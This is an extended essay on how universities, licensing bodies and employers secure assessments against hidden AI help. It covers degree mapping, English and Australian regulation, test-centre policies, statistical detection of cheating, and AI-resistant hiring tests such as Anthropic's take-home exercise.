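A university can leave some modules unsecured if it has secure evidence, somewhere in the degree, for each thing a graduate is supposed to be able to do.

A department first lists the outcomes that the degree requires. For each module, it records which outcomes the assessments test and whether those assessments are secure. It then uses as few secure tasks as it can to cover the outcomes that have no secure assessment. It places these tasks in compulsory modules, because an exam in an optional module doesn't test students who took something else. The tasks should also come late enough in the degree to test whether students have reached the standard required to graduate.

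Consider an imaginary history degree with 24 equally weighted modules over three years and eight required outcomes. The department already holds nine supervised exams, but all nine test knowledge of the period, interpretation of documents and written argument. It has plenty of supervision and no secure evidence at all for the other five outcomes. Four well-chosen tasks would do better:

| Secure task | Outcomes it covers |
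|---|---|
| Second-year written exam | Knowledge of the period; interpreting documents |
| Second-year test on offline computers | Analysing historical data |
| Third-year essay, researched and written over two supervised days | Finding evidence; judging rival interpretations; written argument |
| Third-year viva on the dissertation, with records of meetings with the supervisor | Defending a view aloud; managing a long project |

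The other 20 modules can be open. This looks like a bargain, but it fails if the department simply averages the marks. Imagine a student who scores 30 on each of the four secure modules, where the pass mark is 40, and 75 on each open one. Their average is

(4 × 30 + 20 × 75) / 24 = 67.5

In Britain, a student with that average would normally receive an upper second, the second-highest class of degree, despite failing every test of unaided ability. The department therefore needs a rule that students must pass each secure task, whatever their average.

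Such a rule makes a bad day more damaging. If a competent student has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of the four tasks, and the failures are independent, the chance of failing at least one is about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴). Allowing one resit of each task would cut this to about 1 per cent.

Some outcomes are also harder to secure than the table suggests. A viva and a record of meetings can show that a student understands their dissertation and worked on it for months, but they cannot rule out that AI did much of the research.

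Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), lets universities decide how far to concentrate their secure tasks. TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes three main approaches that have emerged: reform across a whole programme, assurance of learning in every unit, or a combination of the two. It builds on action plans that all Australian higher education providers submitted, and gives equal weight to preparing students for a world full of AI and securing their results.

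In the imaginary history degree, the programme-wide approach requires four secure tasks and the unit-by-unit approach requires 24. If each task were a 15-minute viva for 200 students, the first approach would take 200 examiner hours and the second 1,200. But the unit-by-unit approach allows every module mark to be trusted separately, which matters when a student transfers to another university or leaves with a partial qualification.

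A combination is probably best for most degrees. Under the four-task plan, nobody sits a secure assessment until the second year, so a student could hand in AI-generated work for a year before anyone, including the student, found out how little they had learned. An early supervised test worth very few marks would prevent this. The case for also securing some early modules is strongest in subjects such as mathematics, where later modules depend on earlier ones.

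Mapping a degree also makes the rules more consistent. The QAA heard that individual teachers had made many changes themselves, so students could face quite different rules on AI within one programme. When the department decides which tasks are secure, it can give students one list for the whole degree.

### The English dispute of 2026

In August 2026 the think tank Policy Exchange called on universities to end unsupervised remote exams "immediately". Phil Newton, who also ran the list experiment on British students' AI cheating, wrote its report. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026) gives the main figures, which come from freedom of information requests sent to 120 universities in 2024. Of these universities, 78 per cent relied on remote online exams for marks that counted, and only 10 per cent invigilated all of them online. Around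 a third of the policies for such exams did not mention generative AI, and 70 per cent of universities planned to keep using unsupervised online exams.

The figures are two years old, and they count universities rather than marks, so they don't show how much of a typical student's degree comes from these exams. The case for ending the exams is still strong, given what happened at Brown and in UNAM's entrance exam. But the headline demand singles out the less common of two insecure assessments. According to the same report, 55 per cent of students had taken remote online exams, while more than 90 per cent had written take-home essays. If a university replaced the exams with take-home essays, it would not make its assessment any more secure.

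Policy Exchange criticises the heavy use of take-home essays and recommends a general return to in-person assessment. It also wants more detailed degree classifications that show what a graduate has learned. Such classifications would suit a two-lane degree very well. The history student with an average of 67.5 would graduate with two marks, 30 for secure work and 75 for open work, and employers could decide which one they cared about.

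A government white paper had promised to support the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, in assessing AI's effects, so that the integrity of assessments and qualifications was "not compromised" (House of Lords Library, *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?*, 2026). On 11 November the regulator and Advance HE published their findings, along with guidance for universities. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, counts more than 300 participants from at least 127 institutions, including 91 students or student representatives. The researchers gathered their views in round tables, workshops and interviews, so the project is good evidence of what people in universities worry about but not of which assessments work.

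The regulator says that secure approaches designed to prevent AI use "will often be the most effective" because they give high confidence that students are showing their own knowledge and skills. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) describes the regulator as urging universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that institutions could face sanctions if their assessments do not meet the regulator's requirements.

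That threat is narrower than it sounds. Participants had asked for greater clarity about how the existing conditions of registration apply to AI, and the Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) presents the guidance as help for institutions considering what they could do. A university is therefore unlikely to get into trouble just for setting coursework. It would be in a much weaker position if it awarded degrees almost entirely on unsupervised work and could not explain how it knew its graduates had the skills it certified.

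Kelly Coate, provost of the private Richmond American University London, called a return to in-person assessment the "worst thing" the sector could do and a poor test of students' skills, according to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026). In *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (2026), Chris Rust objects mainly to how the press presented the advice. Rust points out that the regulator's report used the word "traditional" only once, in a passage on the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments, which includes practical tasks as well as closed-book exams. Rust also traces the much-repeated claim that AI had made it "close to impossible" to assess coursework to a single survey respondent.

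Fleming, the regulator's director of strategy, and Harrison-Graves of Advance HE give much the same answer to both critics. Their examples of assessments that prevent AI use include presentations, performances and practical work as well as exams. They think universities are best placed to decide what suits their own students, and warn that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation. Rust and the regulator therefore disagree less than the headlines imply. Coate's objection still applies to any university that responds by assessing everything through three-hour exams.

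McVitty has a more practical complaint, that the regulator didn't explain enough about how to make assessments valid. Few people dispute that they should be valid, but most universities are trying to change them without a roadmap, with little money and with resistance from some of their own staff.

### What a timed exam leaves out

A three-hour exam can test whether a history student knows the period and can build an argument quickly, but not whether they can spend a month reading, discover that their first idea was wrong, and rewrite the whole essay after a supervisor's criticism. If a degree is supposed to certify that students can do this longer work, the exam is an invalid test of it, no matter how secure the exam is.

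A secure assessment can last more than one day. Suppose 60 students research and write an essay over two six-hour days, on university computers with a library of sources but no access to AI. Two invigilators would work 24 paid hours in total, less than the 30 hours needed to mark the essays at half an hour each. Students could read sources they had never seen and think overnight about how to revise their drafts, though they couldn't make the changes until the next day. Finding a room for two days would probably be harder than paying the invigilators, and staff who spoke to the QAA already had trouble accommodating large groups for ordinary exams.

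Even a two-day secure task is too short to test the sustained work of a month-long project. For a dissertation, a university has to choose between relying on weaker evidence of unaided work, such as drafts, regular meetings and a viva, and making a more modest claim. It could certify that the student completed a substantial project using whatever tools they chose, and that in separate secure tasks they could find evidence and argue from it unaided. The more modest claim seems better because it is true, and it lets the university keep the dissertation, which many students learn a great deal from.

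Formative assessment, which exists only to help students learn and doesn't count towards a qualification, does not need to be secured. A student who has AI write a practice essay loses the practice but gains no unfair marks. However, busy students may stop doing work that earns no marks. Giving it a small share of the marks would encourage them to do it, but would also give them a small reason to cheat. The right share probably varies by subject, and a department could find it by trying different weights.

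Some secure formats also exclude people. Staff and students told the QAA that oral tasks might be hard for some students to access, and exam halls cause similar problems. Offering several secure formats for the same learning outcome would help more than exempting a few students from secure assessment. For example, a student who stammers could answer a viva's questions in writing in a supervised room.

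### Tasks that are supposed to resist AI

Many teachers hope to avoid all this by setting questions that AI cannot answer. The former Liberal Democrat leader Vince Cable called for staff to be trained in "AI-proof" assessment methods when he endorsed Policy Exchange's report. The QAA found that the response institutions mentioned most often was authentic assessment, which asks students to do something resembling work outside the university.

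Authentic tasks do not make an assessment secure, though there are other good reasons to set them. People increasingly use AI at work to write reports, business plans and computer code, so AI can also help students with assignments that closely copy that work. Ipeirotis and Rizakos designed oral exams for New York University students who had been working on projects about AI products, which were highly authentic coursework. After two follow-up questions, many of the students could not explain basic choices in their own submissions.

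Personal tasks do not prevent AI use either. Admissions essays ask applicants about their own lives and ambitions, yet most of the 2025 applicants in the study by Isley and colleagues appear to have used AI for at least one essay. Questions about recent events or local cases used to be safer because early chatbots had no information about events after their training, but current models can search the web and read long documents. On conventional questions, the Open University study found that AI could pass almost all of the level 3 assessments tested, which are roughly at A-level standard.

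A teacher can test whether a task is AI-proof by giving a current model everything that students receive, mixing its answers with students' answers, and asking colleagues to mark them without knowing which are which. If the model passes, the task is not AI-proof. A failure doesn't show that the task is AI-proof, because a more patient user might have got a better answer from the same model, and the next model may pass easily. The teacher would therefore have to repeat the test every time a leading company released a new model.

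Corbin, Dawson and Liu suggest two broad strategies that do not depend on setting tasks AI cannot do. Teachers can assess students' process as well as the final product, and they can link assessments so that later tasks build on a student's earlier work. Both strategies can help, but neither is secure on its own. AI can write a reflective account of a process that never took place, and it can help with every stage of a linked assessment if students do them all at home.

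A single supervised stage makes a large difference. Students might write a proposal and a report at home, then spend an hour in a supervised room applying the report's method to new data. Someone who did not understand the report would struggle, and the teacher could give most of the marks to that hour. The security comes from the supervision, while the link to earlier work makes the hour a better test because the teacher can ask about something that took students weeks.

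Some students told the QAA that process assessment felt like a check on whether they had cheated instead of a chance to show what they had learned, and staff worried about students who felt assessed in almost every class. A few observed stages in a term should be easier to bear than continuous monitoring.

### How good is the evidence for redesign?

Assessment is changing. In surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute and the company Kortext, which *The Perfect Storm* cites, 32 per cent of students in 2024 and 65 per cent in 2026 said the way they were assessed had changed in response to AI. The subject came up in about one in ten of the QAA's external reviews in 2023 and in more than half in 2025.

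These figures count changes, whether or not they were improvements. A student might answer yes because of a new declaration form as readily as because of a new viva. Fleming and Harrison-Graves write that Bath's two-lane model has made its assessments more resilient, but they give no measurements. There is little evidence that a redesigned degree produces more capable graduates or more accurate grades, and much better evidence that supervision reduces cheating.

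A university could improve on this fairly cheaply. If 40 departments were going to redesign their degrees anyway, it could choose 20 at random to go first and give students in all 40 the same kinds of supervised test two years later. Higher scores in the first 20 would suggest that redesign had helped students learn. To see whether it had also made grades more accurate, the university could remove the tests' own marks from students' overall grades, then check how closely those grades matched the test results in each group.

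Such a trial should also record staff hours, because workload may decide whether redesign lasts. Staff told the QAA that vivas, process portfolios and authentic tasks all take considerably longer to design or mark than the work they replace. A department that adds these to its existing coursework will soon run out of staff time, but it might need no more staff hours than it does now if it instead secures four modules properly and sets fewer graded essays in the other 20.

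## Professional certification and licensing exams

People rely on professional certificates when they cannot check what the holder knows. A patient on a ward, for example, cannot question a nurse the way an employer can question a graduate before hiring them. If someone passes a licensing exam with hidden help from AI, the harm may fall on people who had no part in the exam.

The bodies that run these exams can afford better security than most university departments, because candidates' fees pay for seats in commercial test centres that many exams share. But they also have to offer the same exam repeatedly. The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, runs eight times in 2026–27. Bodies that test this often tend to reuse questions, so one leak can help candidates for months.

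### The return to test centres

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has exam centres in more than 90 countries, stopped selling most remote sittings of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025. It moved its scheduled exams into centres from March 2026. According to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, people in countries without a centre can still sit exams remotely, and its sustainability diploma remains available remotely everywhere.

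ACCA attributes the change to concerns about security "as technology evolves". The News International's *World's biggest accountancy body reins in online exams over AI misuse* (2025) reports a more specific warning that developments in AI had increased the risk of abuse. ACCA also argues that having fewer remote exams will help keep its checks effective. This may save staff time, but it doesn't make any single remote exam harder to cheat in.

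The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, announced on 11 February 2026 that almost everyone would have to take the test in a centre from August. Krinsky, in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, calls this change an important deterrent but "not a panacea". About 40 per cent of candidates had been testing remotely, and they accounted for most score holds (results delayed while LSAC investigates). A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely to have a score held as a candidate in a centre. This could be because more people cheated at home, or because webcams and unreliable connections gave staff more to query.

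LSAC's announcement that the LSAT would return to in-person testing does not mention AI. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to businesses that sold cheating services for the remote test in mainland China. The LSAT's move is therefore weak evidence that chatbots drove testing bodies back to centres, though testing in a centre makes it harder to cheat with either chatbots or paid services.

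### Bodies that stayed online

Business schools still accept GMAT scores from exams taken at home. The Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which runs the exam, relies on a secure browser, repeated room scans, and one proctor for every two candidates, compared with one for every 150 in UNAM's entrance exam. GMAC's *Fairness First* (2025) concedes that a "small number of violators may leave no evidence" and asks schools to compare each score with the rest of the application. The advice is sensible, but GMAC cannot know that the number is small if those violators leave no evidence.

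The Duolingo English Test, which many universities accept from foreign applicants, is available only remotely. Its software picks questions from a pool of tens of thousands according to how well the candidate is doing, which Duolingo argues makes leaks much less useful. Because an AI system can answer questions that haven't leaked, Duolingo also depends on its secure application and on software that flags suspicious behaviour, followed by a human review of every recording.

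*When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) tested how well proctors at Duolingo, where the researchers work, correct the software's mistakes. The researchers took 170 sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found anything wrong, and added false alerts that the candidate seemed to be copying text. The proctors did not know about the experiment. Duolingo then told its proctors to uphold an alert only if the video showed suspicious behaviour, and the researchers repeated the test on 170 new sessions.

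| Share of alerts that proctors rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All false alerts | 50% | 71% |
| False alerts, Western candidates | 68% | 87% |
| False alerts, Chinese candidates | 18% | 71% |
| False alerts, Indian candidates | 40% | 58% |
| Alerts that the software had really raised | 9% | 13% |

The software wrongly flags about 1 per cent of honest candidates. Of 100,000 such candidates, it would flag 1,000, and at these rates the proctors would uphold about 500 of the alerts under the original guidelines and 290 under the revised ones. The true numbers could be higher, because Belzak and colleagues planted their alerts in sessions that the software had classified as honest, and someone whose typing does look like copying may also look more suspicious on video. The groups were small, with 17 to 28 Chinese candidates in each round, but the original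 gap between Chinese and Western candidates was too large to be explained by chance.

Cambridge English's *Can at home English tests be trusted for consequential decisions?* accepts remote tests with several layers of security and human oversight, but says test centres may be more appropriate when the stakes are high. Cambridge and Duolingo sell competing tests, so neither is neutral.

The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which licenses American nurses through the NCLEX exam, wants to offer an online version but does not trust the existing technology. In NCSBN's *The Necessity of Innovation* (2025), chief executive Phil Dickison says that today's remote exams "don't meet our standard for security and integrity". NCSBN is developing its own system and has set no launch date. An online exam would have been useful when the pandemic closed test centres. NCSBN needed three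 months to get them reopened, and new nurses could not qualify in the meantime.

Remote testing is harder to defend for licences than for admissions, because patients have no second check on a nurse's competence. A business school that doubts a GMAT score can look at the applicant's grades and hold an interview, and the applicant still has to pass the course.

### What test centres cost candidates

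LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of domestic candidates in November 2025 lived within an hour of a test centre and 99.7 per cent within three hours. Candidates can ask to test remotely if they live more than 180 miles or three hours away. About 7 per cent therefore lived more than an hour away, but only about 0.3 per cent lived more than three hours away. The limit is also based on travel by car, so a poor candidate who relies on buses could have a much longer journey and still not qualify.

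ACCA makes exceptions by country, which is harsher on rural candidates because someone who lives a day's journey from their country's only centre has to travel there. Testing bodies could reduce this unfairness by paying for travel. If LSAC gave $100 to each of the 700 people in the example, the cost would be $7 per candidate across all 10,000.

Home testing also excludes people. GMAC requires a private room, a webcam and a stable connection, and warns that computers belonging to an employer or school may not work. A test centre may be easier for someone who shares a small flat.

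ACCA supports disabled candidates inside its centres. LSAC's centres provide screen-reading, voice-recognition and magnification software, but LSAC has some candidates take the exam at home, such as those who need a person to read the questions aloud, which would disturb others in the room. This is considerate, but it gives anyone who can obtain an exemption a less secure version of the exam. Krinsky says in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that remote candidates will face heightened security and live human proctoring.

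### Statistical checks after the exam

Testing bodies also look for cheating in the answers themselves. Computers record how long each candidate spends on a question. If somebody takes five seconds over a calculation that takes everyone else two minutes, they may have seen the question before.

Other checks compare candidates with one another. Two people who know the subject will share many right answers, so investigators look for shared wrong ones. If a question has three equally tempting wrong options, two honest candidates who both miss it will choose the same option a third of the time. Suppose that two people miss 20 of the same questions. About seven matching answers would be normal, and 18 would be very hard to explain by chance. (Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so a real check has to allow for how often candidates in general choose each one.)

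A jump in someone's score between two attempts is weaker evidence. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, model exams in which luck and other day-to-day differences move each score by about 7 points. The difference between two sittings then has a standard deviation of √2 × 7, or 9.9 points, so a rise of 30 would be very unusual if nothing else had changed. But people who fail usually study before they try again, and some failed the first time because they had a bad day.

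Topaz and Bahl found a correlation of only 0.06 between midterm and final marks in Serrano's class at Brown. The innocent explanations they modelled predicted about 0.4 to 0.7, but a final that tested very different skills could also have produced the low correlation.

The most useful check for leaks compares a candidate's results on exposed questions, which may have leaked, with their results on secret ones that nobody has seen before. If *p*ₑ and *p*ₛ are the shares the candidate got right, *n*ₑ and *n*ₛ the numbers of questions, and *p* the share right overall, the gap measured in standard errors is

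*z* = (*p*ₑ − *p*ₛ) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*ₑ + 1/*n*ₛ))

Imagine an exam with 50 exposed questions and 50 secret ones of equal difficulty. A candidate gets 45 of the exposed questions right and 30 of the secret ones, so *p* is 0.75 and

*z* = (0.90 − 0.60) / √(0.75 × 0.25 × 0.04) ≈ 3.5

About one honest candidate in 3,800 would show a gap this large in favour of the exposed questions by chance alone. Among 10,000 honest candidates, that would be two or three people, so the gap alone is not conclusive.

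Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection*, developed a method that doesn't need to be told which questions have leaked. They start from a standard model in which the log-odds of a right answer equal the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. They then add a bonus, δ, which applies only when someone with advance knowledge meets a leaked question:

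log-odds = ability − difficulty + δ

The software looks for groups of people and questions that best fit this pattern. Chen and colleagues tried it on a real licensing test with 1,624 candidates and 170 questions. The testing body's own investigation had identified 41 likely cheaters and 64 leaked questions. The estimated δ was 0.895, which would raise a candidate's chance of answering a leaked question correctly from 60 to 79 per cent.

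Total scores barely helped to identify the 41 candidates (AUC 0.55), probably because cheating had raised many weak candidates' scores to about average. The model reached an AUC of 0.87 using answers alone and 0.89 using response times as well. When Chen and colleagues allowed a tenth of the flags to be wrong, the model flagged 65 people, of whom six or seven were probably innocent. They recommend using such results only to decide whom to investigate.

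### When the helper is an AI

Comparing scores on secret and exposed questions is a good way to catch candidates with leaked answers, because they do well on the questions that leaked. It can miss candidates who use a chatbot, since they can do well on every question. If the person in the earlier example had used AI throughout and got 45 right in each set, *z* would be zero and the person would appear honest.

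Comparing candidates' wrong answers may still expose cheating, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer. Two candidates who have never met could therefore give similar wrong answers because both asked a chatbot, and an investigator could mistake this form of cheating for collusion.

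A testing body could look for chatbot use by giving its questions to the leading chatbots and checking which candidates repeat their errors. Suppose a chatbot gets ten questions wrong, and an honest candidate has a 15 per cent chance of choosing the same wrong option on each. The chance of matching all ten is less than one in 100 million. The check becomes weaker as chatbots improve, because there are fewer errors to match. If a better chatbot gets only two questions wrong, the chance of matching both is 2.25 per cent, which would put 225 of every 10,000 honest candidates under suspicion.

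It is also weak against candidates who use AI only for the questions they find hardest. Topaz and Bahl cite simulations by Wollack in which a test for copying had good power only when a candidate had copied at least 20 per cent of the answers in an 80-question exam, or 30 per cent in a 40-question one.

Researchers have also looked for patterns of right and wrong answers that would be odd for a human, such as answering hard questions correctly and missing easy ones. *Applying IRT to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* reports that this approach showed clear differences between people and the premium versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* adapts a method for finding questions that are biased against a demographic group to find questions that are unusually easy or hard for chatbots.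 Both approaches work only if the chatbot gets some questions wrong, because a chatbot's perfect set of answers has the same pattern as an excellent candidate's.

Response times might help detect AI use, since a candidate consulting an AI may spend about as long on easy questions as on hard ones. But a candidate could hide this pattern by waiting longer before answering hard questions, and some honest candidates also work at a steady pace. For exams that current AI can pass easily, keeping AI out of the exam room is much more promising than trying to detect its use from the results.

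### Cancelling a score without proving intent

A testing body can decide whether it trusts a score enough to vouch for it, which is often easier than showing that someone broke a rule, as a university must when it accuses a student of cheating. GMAC reserves the right to revoke any score it has a good-faith reason to doubt, and may offer a free retake when its audit is ambiguous. Candidates have seven days to appeal. More than 90 per cent of cancellations happen before any school sees the score.

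When GMAC revokes a score that a school has already received, it gives the school a code showing whether the reason was a technical problem (such as a power cut), a violation, or a serious violation. Without the code, a school might assume that every applicant with a revoked score had cheated.

Suppose an audit identifies 100 candidates who each have an even chance of having cheated. Convicting them all would mean finding about 50 honest people guilty. Suppose instead that they all resit the exam, and that 90 per cent of the honest candidates pass but only 10 per cent of the cheats do. Of the 50 people who pass, 45 are honest. Five honest candidates fail, but without being accused of cheating.

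A retest has to be more secure than the original exam, or candidates could use the same hidden AI assistance again. Retesting is also hard on honest candidates whose ability is close to the pass mark, because about half of them will fail the second time by chance. The testing body could let a pass stand if the new score is within the normal range of variation, but some weak candidates who cheated would then keep their certificates.

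Even a free retest can harm the candidate, who may miss an application deadline or be unable to start work. Cancellation is also a weak deterrent, because a cheat who loses the score is hardly worse off than before the exam. GMAC therefore bans people for serious violations, such as sending somebody else to take the test. A ban is a punishment, so the testing body should have to prove the violation first.

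### Certificates that rest on coursework

Many vocational certificates depend on a portfolio that the candidate builds over months, often at work. Ofqual requires the bodies that award them to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent malpractice, and its advice note of 27 April 2026 explains what this might mean for AI. Ofqual asks each body to take steps in proportion to the risk rather than prescribing one set of precautions for every qualification, and the note creates no new rules.

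Ofqual considers written work, images, audio and code easier for AI to produce than a live demonstration or a physical object. The risk of AI misuse is also greater when candidates work unsupervised for long periods, or when they must pass the assessment to qualify. An unsupervised written portfolio that every candidate must pass has most of these risk factors.

A childcare certificate might ask candidates to write an account of how they calmed a distressed child, and a chatbot could invent the whole incident. The awarding body could ask for a signed statement from the candidate's manager, have an assessor question the candidate about the account, or replace the account with an observed session in a nursery. The observed session would be the most convincing and would test the skill more directly than a written account. Ofqual says that if no effective or proportionate precaution exists, the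 awarding body may need to remove or replace the assessment.

Ofqual warns that moderators who concentrate on finding AI may neglect their other checks, and that a precaution that works in one training centre may fail in another. It recommends that candidates sign declarations before they start, confirming that they understand the rules.

Ofqual had already written to the exam boards in March. In its *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* (2026), it demanded a more rigorous approach to confirming who had done coursework and asked for a plan by the end of the month. It acknowledged that the boards had detected relatively few cases of AI misuse. Almost half of the roughly 5,000 malpractice cases a year involved phones and other devices in exam halls, but this does not show that phones are the bigger problem, because an invigilator can see a phone, while a moderator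 often cannot tell that AI wrote a portfolio.

### Unaided competence or competence with tools

If almost everyone in a profession uses AI, the case for certifying that people can work without it depends partly on how quickly they have to act. A nurse whose patient stops breathing needs to know what to do at once, before consulting anything. This is a strong reason to test emergency care without AI, but it has little bearing on an accountant who has a week to prepare a tax return.

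The argument that applies to more professions is that somebody has to notice when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake in 5 of every 100 tax returns. An accountant who finds three of these mistakes leaves the clients with two, but if the accountant finds none, the clients have paid a fee for the same returns they could have got by using the AI themselves.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives a reason to doubt that a second AI could do the checking. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the vote did not always select it. A lawyer who knew the subject might have done better, although the study did not test whether lawyers would fall for the same tempting wrong options.

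Accountability is a weaker argument for unaided exams. Professionals should answer for the documents they sign, but they already answer for work done with tools whose job they could not do themselves, such as a radiologist's scanner. Accountability requires the ability to judge when to rely on the tool.

The argument for allowing AI in the exam is that banning it may make the results less valid. If accountants use AI every day, a test that bans it may fail people who would do the job well and pass people who use the tools badly. Where a qualification assesses the use of AI, Ofqual suggests setting clear limits and wants the other parts of the assessment to stay secure. But a pass in an AI-assisted exam may depend more on the software than on the candidate, and the software will change many times during a career. The certifying body should at least give every candidate the same system, and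 might have to retest people's use of AI every few years.

For most professions, the best answer is probably two papers, one with AI and one without, that candidates must pass separately, much like the two lanes at Sydney. The paper without AI could also test whether candidates can check AI's work. An accountancy candidate might receive 20 tax returns prepared by AI, four of them with serious errors, and have to find and explain the errors. The examiners would also count the correct returns that the candidate rejected, because a candidate who rejected all 20 would catch every return with an error.

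## Hiring tests and job applications

A university that suspects a student of using AI has to hear the student's side and give reasons, but an employer can reject an applicant on a hunch and, with 200 applicants for one job, pick someone else. Employers therefore worry less about proving AI use than about whether they can still tell from each stage of hiring who can do the job.

| Stage | What it is meant to show | What hidden AI help does to it |
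|---|---|---|
| Written application | Interest in the job and suitability for it | Anyone can send a tailored letter in seconds |
| Take-home task | Skill at realistic work | A model may do the whole task |
| Online test | Reasoning, knowledge or personality | A model can choose the answers |
| Remote interview | Understanding and quick thinking | Candidates can read out a model's answers |
| In-person interview | Understanding and quick thinking | Candidates need a concealed device |
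| Trial work | Performance in the job itself | Little, if the job allows AI |

### Cover letters as costly signals

Employers used to learn something from a good cover letter partly because it took effort to write. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, an action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. Suppose a tailored letter raises the chance of getting a $100 programming job by 10 percentage points, so it is worth $10. A suitable programmer can write one in five minutes, while an unsuitable one needs half an hour. If both value their time at $30 an hour, the letter costs the suitable programmer $2.50 and the unsuitable one $15, so only the suitable one writes it. With a chatbot, the cost is close to zero for both, so both send a letter and the employer learns nothing from receiving one.

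In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this idea on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it engaged with the particular job. They gave no credit for tailoring when a freelancer had copied nearly all the text from another of their proposals.

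Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. By spring 2024, it was worth about $15. Because scores had also become more spread out, the value of each point fell more steeply, from about $9.20 to $3.30. Better proposals had also predicted that a freelancer would complete the job successfully, but after ChatGPT they no longer did. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took the least time tended to score highest.

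To estimate how this affects who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and then removed the written proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. More able freelancers tended to charge more, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had little except price to judge them by. The simulation is closer to a worst case than to the market in 2024, when good proposals still had some value. The researchers had to infer ability from freelancers' prices and effort, because nobody had measured it directly.

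Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com. They found that employers shifted their attention from cover letters to freelancers' past work on the site, and they saw no change in overall hiring rates or wages over six months. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A market can fill as many jobs as before with less able people, and Galdin and Silbert's simulation predicts only a 1.5 per cent fall in hiring. (It does predict a 5 per cent fall in wages.)

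Banning AI from cover letters would not make them informative again, because employers could rarely tell who had obeyed. Employers who mark down letters that sound like AI, as admissions officers did with essays, would also penalise some honest applicants. Judging applicants on past work is better, but it puts people looking for their first job at a disadvantage.

### Anthropic's take-home test

A take-home task gives candidates a few hours to do work similar to the real job at their own desks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used one since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make AI software run faster on its chips. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, a January 2026 company post by Hume, describes how successive Claude models came to match the candidates' performance.

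Candidates taking Anthropic's take-home test originally had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, with better scores for using fewer clock cycles. Anthropic normally asks people to do take-home tasks without AI, but it allowed AI for this one. About 1,000 people completed the test in its first year and a half. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude. A new model, Claude Opus 4, then beat nearly all of them. Hume designed a second, two-hour version that started at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. Within months, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and matched the best human score in two hours.

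Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume resisted, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers would have AI on the job. Others wanted to require candidates to beat Claude by a clear margin. But candidates typically spend half of the two-hour test reading the problem, and by then Claude is well ahead, so their best strategy might have been to let Claude do the work.

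Hume next tried a difficult problem from real work at Anthropic, but Opus 4.5 solved that too, probably because engineers elsewhere had written a lot about similar problems. The third version of the test uses puzzles with a tiny, deliberately awkward set of programming instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried on it. Candidates get no debugging tools, so they have to judge which tools are worth building, with or without AI. The puzzles resemble the job much less than the original task did, and Hume concludes that realism "may be a luxury we no longer have".

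A test that allows AI can rank candidates only while a person working with a model does better than the model alone. After that, every sensible candidate submits the model's answer and gets about the same score. The first version of Anthropic's test lasted a little over a year, and the second lasted several months. Anthropic's models have improved considerably since January 2026, so the third may have needed replacing too. Anthropic can at least try its questions on a new Claude model before its release, but most employers get a new model no earlier than their candidates do.

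### Checking an online test under supervision

Long before chatbots, people taking an online test at home could look up answers or ask a friend. Unsupervised candidates tend to score higher when answers are easy to find. Some employers therefore screen applicants with a cheap unsupervised test, then give those who pass a short supervised one, called a verification test.

A lower score the second time proves little, because short tests are imprecise. The employer needs to know whether the drop is larger than the imprecision of the two tests would explain. If θᵤ and θᵥ are the estimates of a candidate's ability from the unsupervised and verification tests, and SEᵤ and SEᵥ are their standard errors, then

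*z* = (θᵤ − θᵥ) / √(SEᵤ² + SEᵥ²)

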